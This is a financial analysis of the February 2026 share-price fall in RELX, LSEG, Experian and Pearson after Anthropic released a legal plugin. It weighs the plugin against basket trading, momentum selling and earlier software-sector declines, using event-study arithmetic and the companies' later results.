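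Pearson's chief executive, Omar Abbosh, accepted that free AI was a problem for some companies. In Pearson's *2025 Full Year Results* (2026), he said the danger was greatest for purely digital products bought by the people who use them. Pearson's closest example was Mondly, a language-learning app that it had started selling to institutions instead of individuals a year earlier.

University courseware is better protected than Mondly was, because lecturers usually choose it and connect it to the university's systems. About 44 per cent of Pearson's revenue in that market comes from "inclusive access", in which a university arranges materials for everyone on a course. A student who finds a free alternative cannot cancel the contract, though a lecturer can choose something else the following year.

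Abbosh also pointed out that people once expected free textbooks to destroy companies like Pearson. Academics produced good ones, but keeping them up to date and matching them to courses and tests was too much work for most lecturers. This is a useful precedent, but AI reduces that work. Pearson said its AI tools had cut content editing time by at least 40 per cent and translation costs by nearly a third. A university or a small publisher could make some of the same savings.

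There was little sign by then that students had stopped using paid courseware. Nick Dempsey of Barclays told Pearson that its rival Cengage had grown 10 per cent in American higher education in 2025, and that McGraw Hill had grown more. Pearson's slower growth probably had more to do with these competitors than with AI.

Pearson's shares fell 7.7 per cent in a day, although digital courseware made only about 10 per cent of its profit. Ignoring debt and valuing each pound of profit equally, the fall was equivalent to about three-quarters of the courseware business's value. More than 80 per cent of profit came from assessments and virtual schools, for which the argument against Pearson is much weaker.

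A professional exam is valuable because employers and regulators trust the result. They still need to know whether a trainee accountant can answer the questions, even if an AI model can answer them all. AI may even make supervised exams more useful, because applicants can now produce impressive written work with little knowledge. Pearson delivers exams through about 20,000 secure sites, with identity checks and controlled handling of the papers. Its customers include ACCA, the accountancy body, and technology companies such as Google and Salesforce that certify people to use their products. Pearson said it kept 96 per cent of contracts due for renewal, despite losing New Jersey's school tests.

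AI could still reduce the number of people who take exams. Ciarán Donnelly of Citi asked how higher unemployment would affect Pearson's corporate training business if its prices depended on headcount. Sally Johnson, Pearson's finance chief, replied that the company's partnerships with large companies were based on committed spending. But customers for professional exams mostly pay per exam, and if firms hired fewer junior accountants and programmers, fewer people would need to qualify. This seems a more serious long-term risk than cheating or free study help, though it has little to do with Anthropic's legal plugin.

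### Why the shares moved as a group

Abbosh thought part of Pearson's problem was "passive investing happening in bundles", in which investors grouped it with media or education technology companies. Falls elsewhere in the market support the general idea. S&P Global and FactSet, two American suppliers of financial data, also fell on 3 February. HgCapital Trust, which invests in private software companies, lost 10 per cent, according to *Finsbury Growth tumbles as Anthropic provokes AI sell-off*, published by the AIC, the trade body for investment companies.

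Investors were already sorting companies into AI winners and losers. On Monday 2 February, the day before the fall, Barclays published a survey in which fund managers ranked the advertising groups WPP, Omnicom and Publicis as the top "AI losers" in European media, according to Reuters' *AI concerns pummel European software stocks* (2026). The research firm AlphaValue kept its own lists of European winners and losers. Its *AI European Dividing Line* puts the gap between the two groups' returns at 70 per cent over 12 months.

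Banks also turn such lists into baskets, which let a client buy or bet against many shares in one trade. Suppose a basket contains equal amounts of 20 companies and a hedge fund sells £100m of it. The bank handling the trade might sell £5m of each share to offset its own risk. It would then sell as much of an exam company as of a legal software company, without anyone needing to judge the exam company's prospects.

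UBS tracks baskets of this kind. MUFG's *AI Disruption Fears Rolling Through Business Models and Markets* (2026) compared UBS's American and European "AI winners" with its companies at risk, and reported that worry about AI disruption had spread in 2026 to financial, professional services and logistics companies. The paper documents the baskets' performance but not how much money was trading in them, so their effect on LSEG, Experian and Pearson on 3 February is an inference, though a reasonable one.

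AlphaValue blamed momentum traders, who buy shares that have been rising and sell those that have been falling. Such trading can continue without any news about the companies. AlphaValue was less sure that betting against the fallen shares still made sense, because they had become cheap.

Two commentaries more directly support the idea that investors sold first and planned to distinguish between the companies later. Ten days after the fall, Michael Bolliger of UBS wrote in *Artificial intelligence and software* (2026) that the drop in software shares was partly justified but "too indiscriminate". Quilter Cheviot's *the other ai story* used the heading "Shooting first" and noted that the steep falls in January and February had come without a run of profit warnings. Both commentaries offer professional judgements about the market rather than sellers' own accounts of their thinking.

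Selling the whole group can be sensible for an individual investor. Many people owned these shares for steady, predictable growth. If they suspected that AI would badly damage one or two of the companies but could not tell which, they could sell all of them and buy some back after more research. They would risk missing a rebound but might avoid a much larger loss.

Dan Coatsworth of AJ Bell gave a less dismissive explanation, telling the AIC that so many shares fell because investors feared Anthropic's progress in legal work would soon spread to other fields. On this view, investors knew that LSEG did not review contracts but were worried about the next plugin. Both explanations can be true, and the day's prices are not enough to separate them. But investors did not treat all the companies alike, since LSEG fell nearly twice as far as Experian.

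### Nick Train and the Finsbury trust

The companies also had some of the same shareholders. At the end of 2025, Finsbury Growth & Income had about 45 per cent of its money in Sage, Experian, LSEG and RELX, its four largest holdings. The trust's shares fell more than 5 per cent on 3 February, or over 6 per cent according to the AIC. The next table shows estimates of how much each holding contributed to the trust's fall, based on the AIC's weights and the holdings' falls at the close.

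| Holding | Share of the trust, end of 2025 | Fall on 3 February | Effect on the trust's assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sage | 12.0% | 6.5% | 0.8 points |
| Experian | 11.6% | 6.8% | 0.8 points |
| LSEG | 11.2% | 12.8% | 1.4 points |
| RELX | 10.4% | 14.4% | 1.5 points |
| All four | 45.2% | – | 4.5 points |

The four holdings therefore account for most of Finsbury's fall, but Finsbury probably did not cause their shares to fall. An owner of several shares can spread a fall from one to another by selling them all, for instance to repay investors. Finsbury is an investment trust, so investors who leave normally sell their shares in the trust to someone else, and the manager does not have to sell any holdings to repay them.

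Finsbury was also too small to have contributed much to the fall. The whole trust was worth £847m afterwards, which would make its RELX holding about £90m, compared with RELX's market value of £47bn before the sell-off. Other funds with similar holdings may have sold several of the companies at once, but coverage from that day contains no direct evidence of it. Finsbury's ownership of several of the companies is well documented, but the claim that shared ownership helped spread the fall is an inference, and a weaker one than the claim that baskets did.

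Train bought 25,000 of the trust's shares on 3 February at an average of 776.7p, according to Finsbury Growth & Income Trust (2026). The purchase cost about £194,000 and took his stake to just over 5 per cent of the trust, worth some £45m at that price. Having so much of his own money in the trust shows that he believed his argument, but it also gave him a strong interest in persuading others.

Like Deutsche Bank on RELX, Train argued that AI would need the data these companies owned. He called the selling "indiscriminate" and "arguably even a panic". He said the lawyers who had to check the plugin's work were probably RELX customers. He also pointed out that his data and software companies were buying back their own shares. This is fairly weak evidence, because companies often buy back shares at prices that later prove too high.

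Some doubted Train's judgement on this. Finsbury had trailed the London market for five years in a row, and its assets fell 7.6 per cent in 2025 while the FTSE All-Share index returned 24 per cent, according to City AM's *Nick Train’s Finsbury fund slides further as AI triggers jitters*. James Carthew of the research firm QuotedData told the AIC that investors had paid high prices for these shares because their earnings seemed defensive. He thought Anthropic's news might be "a permanent breach" of those defences.

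Train later said that shareholders "must be alert to the possibility we are wrong", according to the headline of Portfolio Adviser's *Nick Train*, although he still described the worries about AI as incoherent. In May he called the trust's heavy weighting towards digital companies and consumer brands "inappropriate" for recent years, according to *Why Nick Train is ‘reluctant’ to unwind his ‘inappropriate’ positions* (Anelli, 2026). About 58 per cent of the portfolio was then in what he called "digital winners", including RELX, LSEG and Experian, and he did not want to sell them.

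## How much of the fall was due to the legal tool?

Anthropic's legal plugin very probably set off the selling on 3 February, but it explains only part of the fall. RELX lost 14 per cent that day, while data companies without a large legal business lost between 7 and 13 per cent. Investors had been selling software shares for months and already suspected that AI would hurt companies of this kind.

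### The case for the plugin

Traders named the plugin as a cause while the shares were still falling. At 12.29pm Reuters called it "one of the catalysts" for the day's selling, and a minute later Sharecast News pointed to the files Anthropic had published on the website GitHub. During the American session some investors called it the main culprit, according to the news report that LexisNexis republished.

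RELX's shares were heading for their biggest one-day drop since 1988, but the company had announced nothing that could explain the fall. From Friday 30 January to Tuesday 3 February, it published only notices of share purchases and its monthly count of voting rights, according to Investegate's *Relx plc (REL) RNS Announcements*.

The legal publishers also fell early. Marchese (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business*, reported that RELX and its Dutch competitor Wolters Kluwer "began the stock cascade". Thomson Reuters was down 8.3 per cent two hours before New York opened and ended the day with a record loss of 16 per cent.

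The table compares the four London companies with others that fell that day. Some of the foreign figures were taken during trading, so the falls at the close may differ by a percentage point or two.

| Company | Main business | Fall on 3 February | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| LegalZoom | Online legal services | 19.2% | During trading |
| Thomson Reuters | Legal, tax and news information | 16% | Close |
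| RELX | Risk, scientific and legal information | 14.4% | Close |
| Wolters Kluwer | Legal, tax and health information | about 13% | Close |
| LSEG | Financial data and markets | 12.8% | Close |
| Omnicom | Advertising | nearly 10% | During trading |
| FactSet | Financial data | 9% | During trading |
| Morningstar | Investment research | 8% | During trading |
| Pearson | Exams and courseware | 7.7% | Close |
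| Experian | Credit data | 6.8% | Close |
| Sage | Accounting software | 6.5% | Close |
| SAP | Business software | 1.9% | Midday |

The four companies with large legal businesses fell furthest, as one would expect if a legal tool started the selling. SAP, Europe's largest software company, was barely down at midday, so investors were not selling all software shares. LSEG fits the pattern badly, because it sells no legal products but fell almost as far as Wolters Kluwer.

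Later events also suggest that Anthropic's announcements could move particular groups of shares. On 20 February the company released a tool that finds security flaws in software, and shares in security companies fell, according to *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI*. The following Monday it said Claude Code could modernise an old programming language used on IBM systems, and IBM's shares fell sharply. American software shares then rose when Anthropic announced its partnerships, according to The Star's *US software stocks climb as Anthropic announcement sparks relief rally* (2026).

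Anthropic launches products so often that it is easy to match a fall in share prices to one of them. The company said it had released more than 30 products and features in January alone, according to Olson's *Anthropic’s Secret Weapon Is Its Manic Productivity* (2026). Most of them did not cause a rout. Olson was also sceptical about attributing market falls to a single trigger.

### Why did investors wait until Tuesday?

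Anthropic released the plugin on Friday and the shares fell sharply on Tuesday, but the delay was probably only about one trading day. The London market closes at 4.30pm, which is 8.30am in San Francisco, where Anthropic is based, so investors in London probably couldn't trade on the release before Monday.

Fortune (2026) dated the announcement to Monday 2 February and wrote that technology shares lost $285bn in the 24 hours after the tool's debut. The announcement came three days earlier, though 2 February may be closer to when investors noticed it. *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI* gives the same loss but places it four days after the release.

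It is harder to establish how the four London shares moved on Monday. Experian probably changed little. An 18 per cent fall in January from about 3,360p would have left it near 2,755p, and it closed on Monday at 2,740p. LSEG may have lost more than 3 per cent, as a later Reuters report implied. If so, some of the selling in LSEG began before the legal publishers' shares fell sharply. Tuesday's market reports give Monday's closing prices for RELX and Pearson, but no Friday prices to compare them with.

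RELX fell gradually on Tuesday, which suggests that the news, or at least the alarm about it, spread during the morning. But the midday reports cannot show who sold first or why. The fall was already large by then, and reporters were looking for an explanation.

Markets have reacted slowly to AI releases before. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares market reactions to the releases of two Chinese AI models. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, but prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after outside analyses and early figures on its use circulated. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, lost 17 per cent in that period. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, markets reacted almost immediately. Rival Chinese AI companies fell the most, with Zhipu AI losing 35.1 per cent and MiniMax 17.1 per cent.

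The DeepSeek case shows that a delay of a few days does not rule out the plugin as the cause. It is only one example, though, and Taboga did not try to separate either model's effect from that of other news. Both periods came during an earnings season, and the second also overlapped with renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Taboga warned that the falls could not be treated "even as upper bounds" on the models' effects, because good news might have offset some of the losses they caused.

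### What else was pushing the shares down?

American software shares had been falling before Anthropic released the plugin. *Global software stocks hit by Anthropic wake-up call on AI disruption* (Masoni, 2026) reported that they had lost nearly 13 per cent over the five trading days to Tuesday. They fell about 4 per cent on Tuesday itself, so they must have lost around 9 per cent in the previous four sessions, two of which came before the release.

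Software shares fell further over a longer period, losing almost 30 per cent between October 2025 and February 2026, according to *Markets recalibrate amid shifting currents* (2026), a review by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, had lost about 40 per cent of its value before the plugin appeared, according to The Irish Times' *AI hype meets software reality in bloody week for stocks* (2026).

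Even shares in Thomson Reuters, the large company most exposed to a legal tool, had fallen sharply before Tuesday. At one point on Tuesday they were down nearly 18 per cent on the day and 33 per cent since the start of the year. They had therefore lost about 18 per cent by Monday's close, about the same as the fall attributed to the plugin. Earlier in the week National Bank of Canada had cut its price target for the shares from C$300 to C$190, partly because investors were worried that AI would reduce demand for software licences.

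Some of this earlier selling may have been a response to Anthropic's other products. The company launched Cowork on 12 January, and MSCI's *AI's Partners Become its Prey* says that Anthropic's product launches in late 2025 accelerated the sell-off. In that case, Anthropic would have caused more of the decline than the legal plugin did alone.

There was also bad news from individual companies. SAP's shares had fallen more than 16 per cent the week before, after a disappointing forecast for its cloud business. Publicis, the world's largest advertising group by market value, published its results on the morning of 3 February, and its shares dropped more than 9 per cent. These announcements had little bearing on RELX's profits, but they and Barclays' survey of "AI losers" on 2 February gave investors more reason to doubt companies they already thought vulnerable to AI.

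Joseph Sweeney, an adviser at the research firm IBRS, thought people were blaming AI unfairly. In its *SaaSpocalypse?* (2026), Sweeney pointed to changes in how software companies charge, political risks and rising bond yields, which make distant profits worth less today. Rising yields do not explain the fall on 3 February well. RELX's fall was equivalent to investors requiring a return about 0.8 percentage points higher, which is a very large change for one day. The BIS found that long-term American and euro-area yields moved sideways over the winter. A general rise in yields would also have hurt many other shares in the FTSE 100, but the index barely moved.

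### What an event study can measure

Economists use event studies to estimate how much a piece of news changed a share price. A basic one has five steps:

1. Identify the event and the first day on which investors could trade on it. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026), which tests AI models on company filings, assigns a filing made before the market closes to that day and a later one to the next trading day.
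2. Use an earlier period to estimate how the share normally moves with the market. *Human Agreement and Return Association Are Not Interchangeable Criteria* (2026) uses 120 trading days, ending ten days before the period it studies.
3. Work out the return that this relationship would predict for the day of the event, given what the market did.
4. Subtract the predicted return from the actual one. The difference is the abnormal return.
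5. Add up the abnormal returns if the event lasts several days, and check whether the total is large compared with the share's ordinary ups and downs.

The formula is:

**abnormal return = share's return − (α + β × market's return)**

Here α is the share's usual daily return when the market is flat, and β measures how strongly the share responds to the market. A share with a β of 1.5 normally falls 1.5 per cent when the market falls 1 per cent. The simplest version sets α to zero and β to one, and so subtracts the market's return from the share's.

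The FTSE 100 lost 26.97 points, or 0.26 per cent, on 3 February, according to Sharecast News' *FTSE falls as a host of stocks hit by AI worries* (2026). RELX fell 14.35 per cent, so its abnormal return, meaning its return minus the index's, was about −14.1 per cent. The next table also uses as benchmarks the FTSE 250 index of medium-sized companies, which Lakshmi reported down 0.6 per cent, and the software company Sage.

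| Share | Return on 3 February | Minus the FTSE 100 | Minus the FTSE 250 | Minus Sage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RELX | −14.4% | −14.1 points | −13.8 points | −7.9 points |
| LSEG | −12.8% | −12.5 points | −12.2 points | −6.3 points |
| Pearson | −7.7% | −7.5 points | −7.1 points | −1.2 points |
| Experian | −6.8% | −6.5 points | −6.2 points | −0.3 points |

The choice of index and the value of β make little difference, because neither index moved much. If RELX's β were 1.5 instead of 1, its abnormal return would change by only 0.13 percentage points. Movements in the wider market therefore account for almost none of the four falls.

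Abnormal returns cannot show that the plugin caused the falls, because they include the effects of everything else investors learned or worried about that day. For RELX, the calculation gives a fall of 14 points whether the plugin caused 10 and funds selling their shares in all data companies caused 4, or the reverse.

Another problem is that choosing Tuesday because the shares collapsed that day guarantees a large estimated effect. News released late on a Friday is usually matched to Monday's trading, so a careful study would count Monday's returns as well.

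Comparing RELX with Sage is a rough way to separate the causes. Sage's accounting software has little to do with legal research, but its shares had fallen because of the same worries about AI. RELX fell about 8 percentage points more than Sage, and about 5 more than the average of LSEG, FactSet, Morningstar and Experian. If those differences reflect the specific threat to legal publishers, that threat accounts for £2.4bn to £3.7bn of the £6.7bn that RELX shareholders lost.

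This is probably a low estimate of the plugin's effect, since the other companies may have fallen because the plugin changed investors' minds about AI agents in general. Anthropic had released plugins for finance and data analysis at the same time, and on Wednesday the selling spread to the Japanese technology companies NEC, Nomura Research and Fujitsu, which lost between 8 and 11 per cent. Attributing all of these falls to the plugin would mean attributing nearly all of RELX's 14 per cent fall to it, even though it was a small product and investors' fears had been building since October.

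The falls in Experian and Pearson show little sign of any effect beyond the general fear. Experian fell almost exactly as far as Sage. LSEG's extra 6 points are harder to explain, though other pressures on its shares, including possible selling on Monday, may have contributed.

### What research has found since

Academic studies published in 2026 give context for the fall, but none measures how much the legal tool affected the four London shares on 3 February.

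The closest study is *The Gross Margin Paradox* (Sharma, 2026), which examines 135 companies in 18 countries after the release of the 11 plugins. All of them sell software as a service, so the sample is quite unlike a group that includes Pearson and LSEG. The average abnormal return reached −21.31 per cent, assuming an investor bought the shares and held them throughout the period.

Sharma found that different factors mattered over time. On the first day, the shares that normally move most with the market fell furthest, which suggests that investors initially sold without looking closely at each business. Over five days, companies did worse if they had high gross margins (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the product). Over thirty days, debt became important. But Claude Opus 4.6 and several other announcements also came in that period, so the plugins alone did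 not cause the later losses.

In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) looked at 29 model releases by five leading developers. They measured how closely each company's shares followed growth in AI use, based on data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models. They then compared the fifth of companies whose shares followed this growth most closely with the fifth whose shares followed it least.

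From the day of a release to five trading days later, the first group beat the second by 1.7 per cent on average. Adjusting for other influences on returns, such as company size and recent performance, reduced the gap to 0.9 per cent, and the statistical evidence for the smaller gap was fairly weak. The gap started to open before the releases, so some drift in advance seems normal.

A typical release therefore moves share prices by much less than the falls of 3 February. The comparison is loose, since Borri and colleagues studied new models rather than plugins and averaged over large groups of companies, but it does suggest that the falls were more than an ordinary response to AI news.

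Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, used an event study of 31 American-listed companies to examine later announcements by Anthropic. Eight were service companies that maintain or modernise old computer systems, and 16 were financial companies that may depend on such systems. The other seven, including Microsoft and Salesforce, served as the benchmark. Over the three trading days centred on 24 February, the average abnormal return was −6.39 per cent for the service companies and −2.61 per cent for the financial companies.

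Almost all of that came on 23 February, the day IBM's shares fell. When Gong counted only 24 and 25 February, the service companies were down 0.92 per cent and the financial companies were slightly up. Since moving the window by one day nearly removes the effect, there is good reason to be cautious about any estimate that depends on choosing Tuesday 3 February rather than Monday.

Gong also found an abnormal return of −2.22 per cent for the service companies around 27 January, when Anthropic held an online event about using Claude Code in their industry. Anthropic released the legal plugin three days later. Gong described the analysis as exploratory, and the sample is small, but the result supports the view that investors were already sensitive to Anthropic's announcements.

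### Was it an overreaction?

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, called the idea that AI would replace software "illogical" and said that "time will prove itself". Nvidia sells chips to AI developers and benefits when companies adopt AI, so Huang had some interest in reassuring people. But Struta (2026) reported on 9 February that investors and analysts also thought the selling had gone too far, and later that month Dennis Dick of Stock Trader Network told The Star that software shares were "massively oversold".

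Toby Ogg, an analyst at J.P. Morgan, said few investors wanted the shares because new AI companies might take the industry's business or customers might build their own tools. He described the industry as "now being sentenced before trial". Ben Barringer of Quilter Cheviot said uncertainty about what AI agents could do was leading investors to avoid software shares altogether.

Huang and Ogg could both be right. If investors who think a share is cheap are afraid to buy it, a mistaken fall can continue for some time. LSEG's trading on Wednesday 4 February gives some support to this. The shares fell as much as 6.9 per cent and then recovered almost all of the loss by the close, and the value of LSEG's business is unlikely to have changed that much twice in one day.

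*The SaaSpocalypse Paradox* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, argued that the market's fears were inconsistent. Investors worried both that spending on AI would earn poor returns and that AI would replace all software. Arya thought these could not both happen, because AI good enough to replace so much software would be worth the money.

This argument is not quite right, because if AI is cheap and widely available, it might destroy software companies' profits without earning much for its developers. Lars Skovgaard of Danske Bank described a similar combination to Reuters on the day of the fall, saying that software companies might fail to earn back their own spending on AI and might also be "outsmarted" by new releases.

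MSCI had better evidence for an overreaction. Analysts' short-term forecasts of earnings growth at American software companies rose throughout February, and MSCI thought the market might be marking down their shares faster than AI was disrupting their businesses. Dick also believed that much of the disruption was years away. But a share price depends mostly on profits years away, so neither point shows that the fall was too large.

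Private investors, meanwhile, were funding companies that might disrupt the legal industry. Lawhive, a London law firm built around AI, raised $60m two days after the sell-off, according to the Law Gazette, and the legal AI company Legora was in talks to raise $400m at a valuation of at least $5bn. These investors may have been too optimistic, but they evidently shared the stock market's view that AI could take business from established legal companies.

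## What have the companies' results and share prices shown since?

The four companies kept growing after February 2026, and their figures show no sign of customers leaving in large numbers for AI tools. RELX's Legal division, the business closest to Anthropic's plugin, grew faster than it had in 2025. LSEG raised its forecasts, and Pearson left its forecasts unchanged. Experian lowered its growth forecast in November because of weak mortgage lending in the United States. Each share's latest available price was above its close on 2 February, the day before the fall.

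A sudden loss of customers therefore looks unlikely. But investors in February were worried mostly about the long run, and many of the contracts behind the 2026 results were signed before the plugin was released.

### Growth, margins and forecasts

The table shows each company's latest figures, which come mainly from RELX (2026), LSEG's *Q3 2026 Trading Update* (2026) and two dpa-AFX news reports, *Experian Q1 Revenue Up 7% Organically; FY Guidance Unchanged* (2026) and *Pearson 9-month Underlying Revenue Up 5%* (2026).

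| Company | Underlying growth in revenue | Profit margin | Forecast for the financial year |
|---|---|---|---|
| RELX | 7% in the nine months to September | 35.5% in the first half, up from 34.8% | Unchanged: "strong" growth |
| LSEG | 8.6% in the nine months to September | Expected to rise by 1.0 to 1.2 points in 2026, before interest, tax and depreciation | Raised to growth of at least 8% |
| Experian | 7% in the three months to June | 28.5% in the year to March 2026 | Lowered in November |
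| Pearson | 5% in the nine months to September | 17.2% in 2025 | Narrowed in October |

RELX's growth matched its rate for 2025. Over the nine months, its Legal division grew 10 per cent, Risk 8 per cent and Scientific, Technical & Medical 6 per cent (Koopman, 2026, *Relx defies AI disruption fears as growth holds firm*).

RELX's revenue in pounds rose only 2.7 per cent in the first half, as currency movements and the decline of print again held it back. AJ Bell's *Relx eyes year of strong growth as half-year profit and sales climb* (2026) reported that revenue of £4.87bn was slightly below the £4.91bn analysts had expected, while adjusted operating profit was slightly above forecasts.

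Matt Dorset, an analyst at Quilter Cheviot, pointed out in Quilter's *Relx brushes off 'SaaSpocalypse' with good first half as derating looks overdone* (2026) that growth had accelerated in RELX's legal and scientific divisions, the two that investors considered most at risk from AI.

RELX's forecasts are vaguer than they sound. In April, its *Trading Update* (2026) forecast "good to strong" growth from the scientific division, and in July the company changed this to "strong". Nick Luff, the chief financial officer, said in the *Half Year Results 2026* (2026) that RELX calls any growth rate of 6 per cent or more strong. The unchanged forecast for Legal would therefore still be correct if the division's growth fell from 10 to 6 per cent.

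AI may even have helped the scientific division. Researchers submitted over 20 per cent more articles to its journals in the first half, and RELX published 7 per cent more. Erik Engstrom, the chief executive, thought one reason was tools that made researchers more productive. Publishing provides a little over half of the division's revenue, so the division's faster growth is not good evidence of how its research databases are performing, and those compete more directly with AI assistants.

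When Steve Liechti of Deutsche Numis asked about Claude for Science, Anthropic's product for scientists, Engstrom said it mostly supported the conduct of research, often in drug development, whereas RELX's LeapSpace helped people find and use published work. He called such tools "not a competition at all". The number of active LeapSpace users almost doubled between March and June, but that included people on trials, and RELX did not report how many active users also used Claude.

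### What LexisNexis's AI sales include

Engstrom told analysts in July that about 90 per cent of the value of LexisNexis's new sales in 2026 came from its AI platform, Lexis+ with Protégé. *Lexisnexis* (Karpmyr, 2026) reports that Legal was also RELX's fastest-growing division, with first-half revenue of £959m. But the 90 per cent figure leaves out the existing subscriptions that bring in most of Legal's revenue, as well as customers who cancel or negotiate a lower price. LexisNexis also sells the AI assistant as part of its main research platform, so a firm that mainly wants the case law still counts towards the AI total.

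If, for example, a division with yearly revenue of £1,900m made new sales of £100m, and 90 per cent of those were of the AI platform, the platform's new sales would be £90m, or less than 5 per cent of revenue. Engstrom did not give the real amount, but he said new sales were a small part of RELX's revenue and might not be a good guide even to the following 12 months. He considered them more useful as a sign of momentum.

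The figure for renewals covers more of the business. Lexis+ with Protégé accounted for roughly three-quarters of the value of Legal's renewals, so the platform had spread well beyond new customers. This isn't a renewal rate, because a firm that left LexisNexis altogether would drop out of the calculation and the share could stay at three-quarters. In April, RELX described renewals as strong but did not say what proportion of customers had renewed.

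It is also unclear how long the platform can keep raising Legal's growth. If firms' spending rises only once, when they move to it, growth should slow after most have moved. Nick Dempsey of Barclays asked how much growth came from these upgrades and how much from customers who had already upgraded and were buying more. Engstrom did not break the growth down. He said the upgrade was the start of the opportunity and compared it to the move from print to electronic products, which had to happen before RELX could sell analysis tools.

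Adam Berlin of Goldman Sachs asked for an example of something LexisNexis had recently launched and charged for in addition to the upgrade. Luff named Lex Machina, which LexisNexis had recently built into the platform. It analyses past cases to help lawyers judge whether to take a new one and how long it might last. Luff did not say how much customers paid for it.

Customers were using the platform more. Engstrom said that the number of users was growing faster than the number of institutions, and usage faster still. The extra use adds to what RELX pays for AI models, but Luff put those costs at less than 1 per cent of the group's total. RELX's total costs in the first half were about £3.1bn, so it spent less than about £31m on the models, which it can easily afford for now.

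RELX's newer competitors are growing quickly too. Will Packer of BNP Paribas said that Harvey and Legora had reported combined annual recurring revenue of more than $400m. RELX's Legal division brings in about $2.6bn a year at its first-half rate, so the two together were already around a sixth of its size. Packer asked for comparable figures on LexisNexis's AI tools, but Engstrom instead estimated that legal information was worth about $5bn a year in the United States, and legal software about $25bn.

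The results so far fit Engstrom's view that Harvey and Legora can grow without taking revenue from LexisNexis. They would also fit if law firms were paying for LexisNexis and either Harvey or Legora while deciding which one they need.

Thomson Reuters, which had connected its assistant to Claude, also did well. Its revenue rose 10 per cent in the third quarter, and its legal, tax and corporate businesses together grew more than 10 per cent, according to trend.at's *Thomson Reuters steigert Umsatz und hebt Jahresziele an* (2026). It raised its growth forecast for the year from about 8 per cent to between 8.5 and 9 per cent. Both of the large legal publishers are growing at about 10 per cent, so there is little sign yet that lawyers are spending less on research.

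### LSEG's growth came mostly from its markets

LSEG had the best year of the four. In February it forecast growth of 6.5 to 7.5 per cent for 2026. By October it expected at least 8 per cent, which would be its fastest growth since 2018. This was at least its second increase of the year, according to dpa-AFX's *Deusche-Börse-Konkurrent LSE hebt Ziele erneut an* (2026). Growth was 8.8 per cent in the third quarter and 8.6 per cent over the first nine months, which implies about 8.5 per cent in the first half.

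Most of this growth came from businesses that investors had not been worried about. The next table shows the divisions' estimated contributions in the third quarter, with their 2025 income as weights.

| Division | Growth in the third quarter | Estimated share of LSEG's growth |
|---|---|---|
| Markets | 12.5% | 54% |
| Data & Analytics | 5.2% | 26% |
| FTSE Russell | 10.2% | 13% |
| Risk Intelligence | 9.8% | 7% |

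LSEG's higher forecast for the group is weak evidence about the effect of AI. The company attributed part of the growth in Markets to economic and geopolitical uncertainty, which makes people trade more, and Data & Analytics, the division that includes Workspace, grew more slowly than any other. Still, that division's growth of 5.2 per cent suggests it is not losing customers rapidly, particularly as LSEG said growth across its subscription businesses was accelerating.

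By October, 95 per cent of LSEG's 200 largest customers were using its AI products, and more than two-thirds of the top 50 had a connector. Adoption was therefore wide among large banks and fund managers, but these figures don't measure how much customers used the products or paid for them. LSEG expected the products to contribute more to revenue over time.

LSEG also agreed to buy Octus, which supplies information on private credit, and Trumid, which runs a trading service for corporate debt, for a total of about $5.3bn. David Schwimmer, LSEG's chief executive, described Octus's products as proprietary. If the purchases go through, LSEG will depend a little less on the screens that investors thought AI might replace, but the acquired revenue will make its total growth harder to interpret.

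### Experian's lower forecast and Pearson's faster growth

Experian's results in May were good, with organic growth of 8 per cent for the year to March. Growth was 7 per cent in the following quarter, and the company did not change its forecast. In November it reported higher sales and profit for the half-year but lowered its growth forecast, according to BFM Bourse's *Experian abaisse sa prévision de croissance*.

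A second report, BFM Bourse's *Les analystes à l'achat sur Experian malgré le coup de frein*, explained that this was because high interest rates were holding back American home loans. When fewer people apply for mortgages, lenders order fewer credit checks. Experian has always been exposed to this. Analysts still recommended the shares. The headline of Morningstar's *EXPN*, published the same month, predicted that demand for Experian's credit records would be resilient to AI.

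However, weak mortgage lending could hide other problems in the total, such as banks writing more of their own decision software. Growth excluding mortgages is a better test, and it was 9 per cent in North America in the year to March.

Pearson's revenue rose from £1,722m to £1,779m in the first half, with underlying growth of 4 per cent (Pearson, 2026). Growth reached 6 per cent in the third quarter, which Pearson said was in line with expectations. BFM Bourse's *Pearson accélère au troisième trimestre et resserre sa prévision* reported that the company had narrowed its forecast for the year. In February, Pearson had forecast adjusted operating profit of £640m to £685m.

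Pearson (2026) presented AI as a benefit, because people would need to learn new skills as their jobs changed. That may be true of its professional exams and workplace training. But the group's growth rate is a poor guide to how its digital courseware is doing, because courseware makes only about a tenth of the profit. Many students could stop using it before the total changed much.

### Where the shares went

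The next table compares recent prices with the closing prices on 2 and 3 February. Of the latest prices, only LSEG's is a closing price, and it dates from before the results described above. Experian's is the average price it paid for its own shares on 26 November, according to its *Transaction in Own Shares*. RELX's April price comes from Alliance News' *Relx guides annual revenue, profit growth amid positive start to 2026* (2026). RELX's October price is an estimate, the £51bn market value that Koopman reported divided by roughly 1.75bn shares.

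| Share | Close, 2 February | Close, 3 February | Later price | Change from 2 February | Change from 3 February |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RELX | 2,585p | 2,214p | 2,690p on the morning of 23 April | up 4% | up 21% |
| RELX | 2,585p | 2,214p | about 2,900p on 22 October | up about 12% | up about 31% |
| LSEG | 8,234p | 7,180p | 8,860p at the close on 27 February | up 8% | up 23% |
| Experian | 2,740p | 2,555p | 3,037p on average on 26 November | up 11% | up 19% |
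| Pearson | 969.6p | 894.6p | about 1,147p in June | up about 18% | up about 28% |

The dates in the table are up to nine months apart, so readers cannot use it to rank the four companies. It also does not show that they beat the market, since the FTSE 100 rose 5.5 per cent in February alone, more than RELX had gained by late April.

RELX's recovery was uneven. Its market value fell from about £49bn in April to £43bn on 22 July, the day before its half-year results, then rose to £46bn by 3 August (RELX, 2026). The rise of about 7 per cent in 12 days suggests that the results reassured some investors. In mid-August the shares were still about 26 per cent lower than a year earlier, according to Bowman (2026) in *ii view*.

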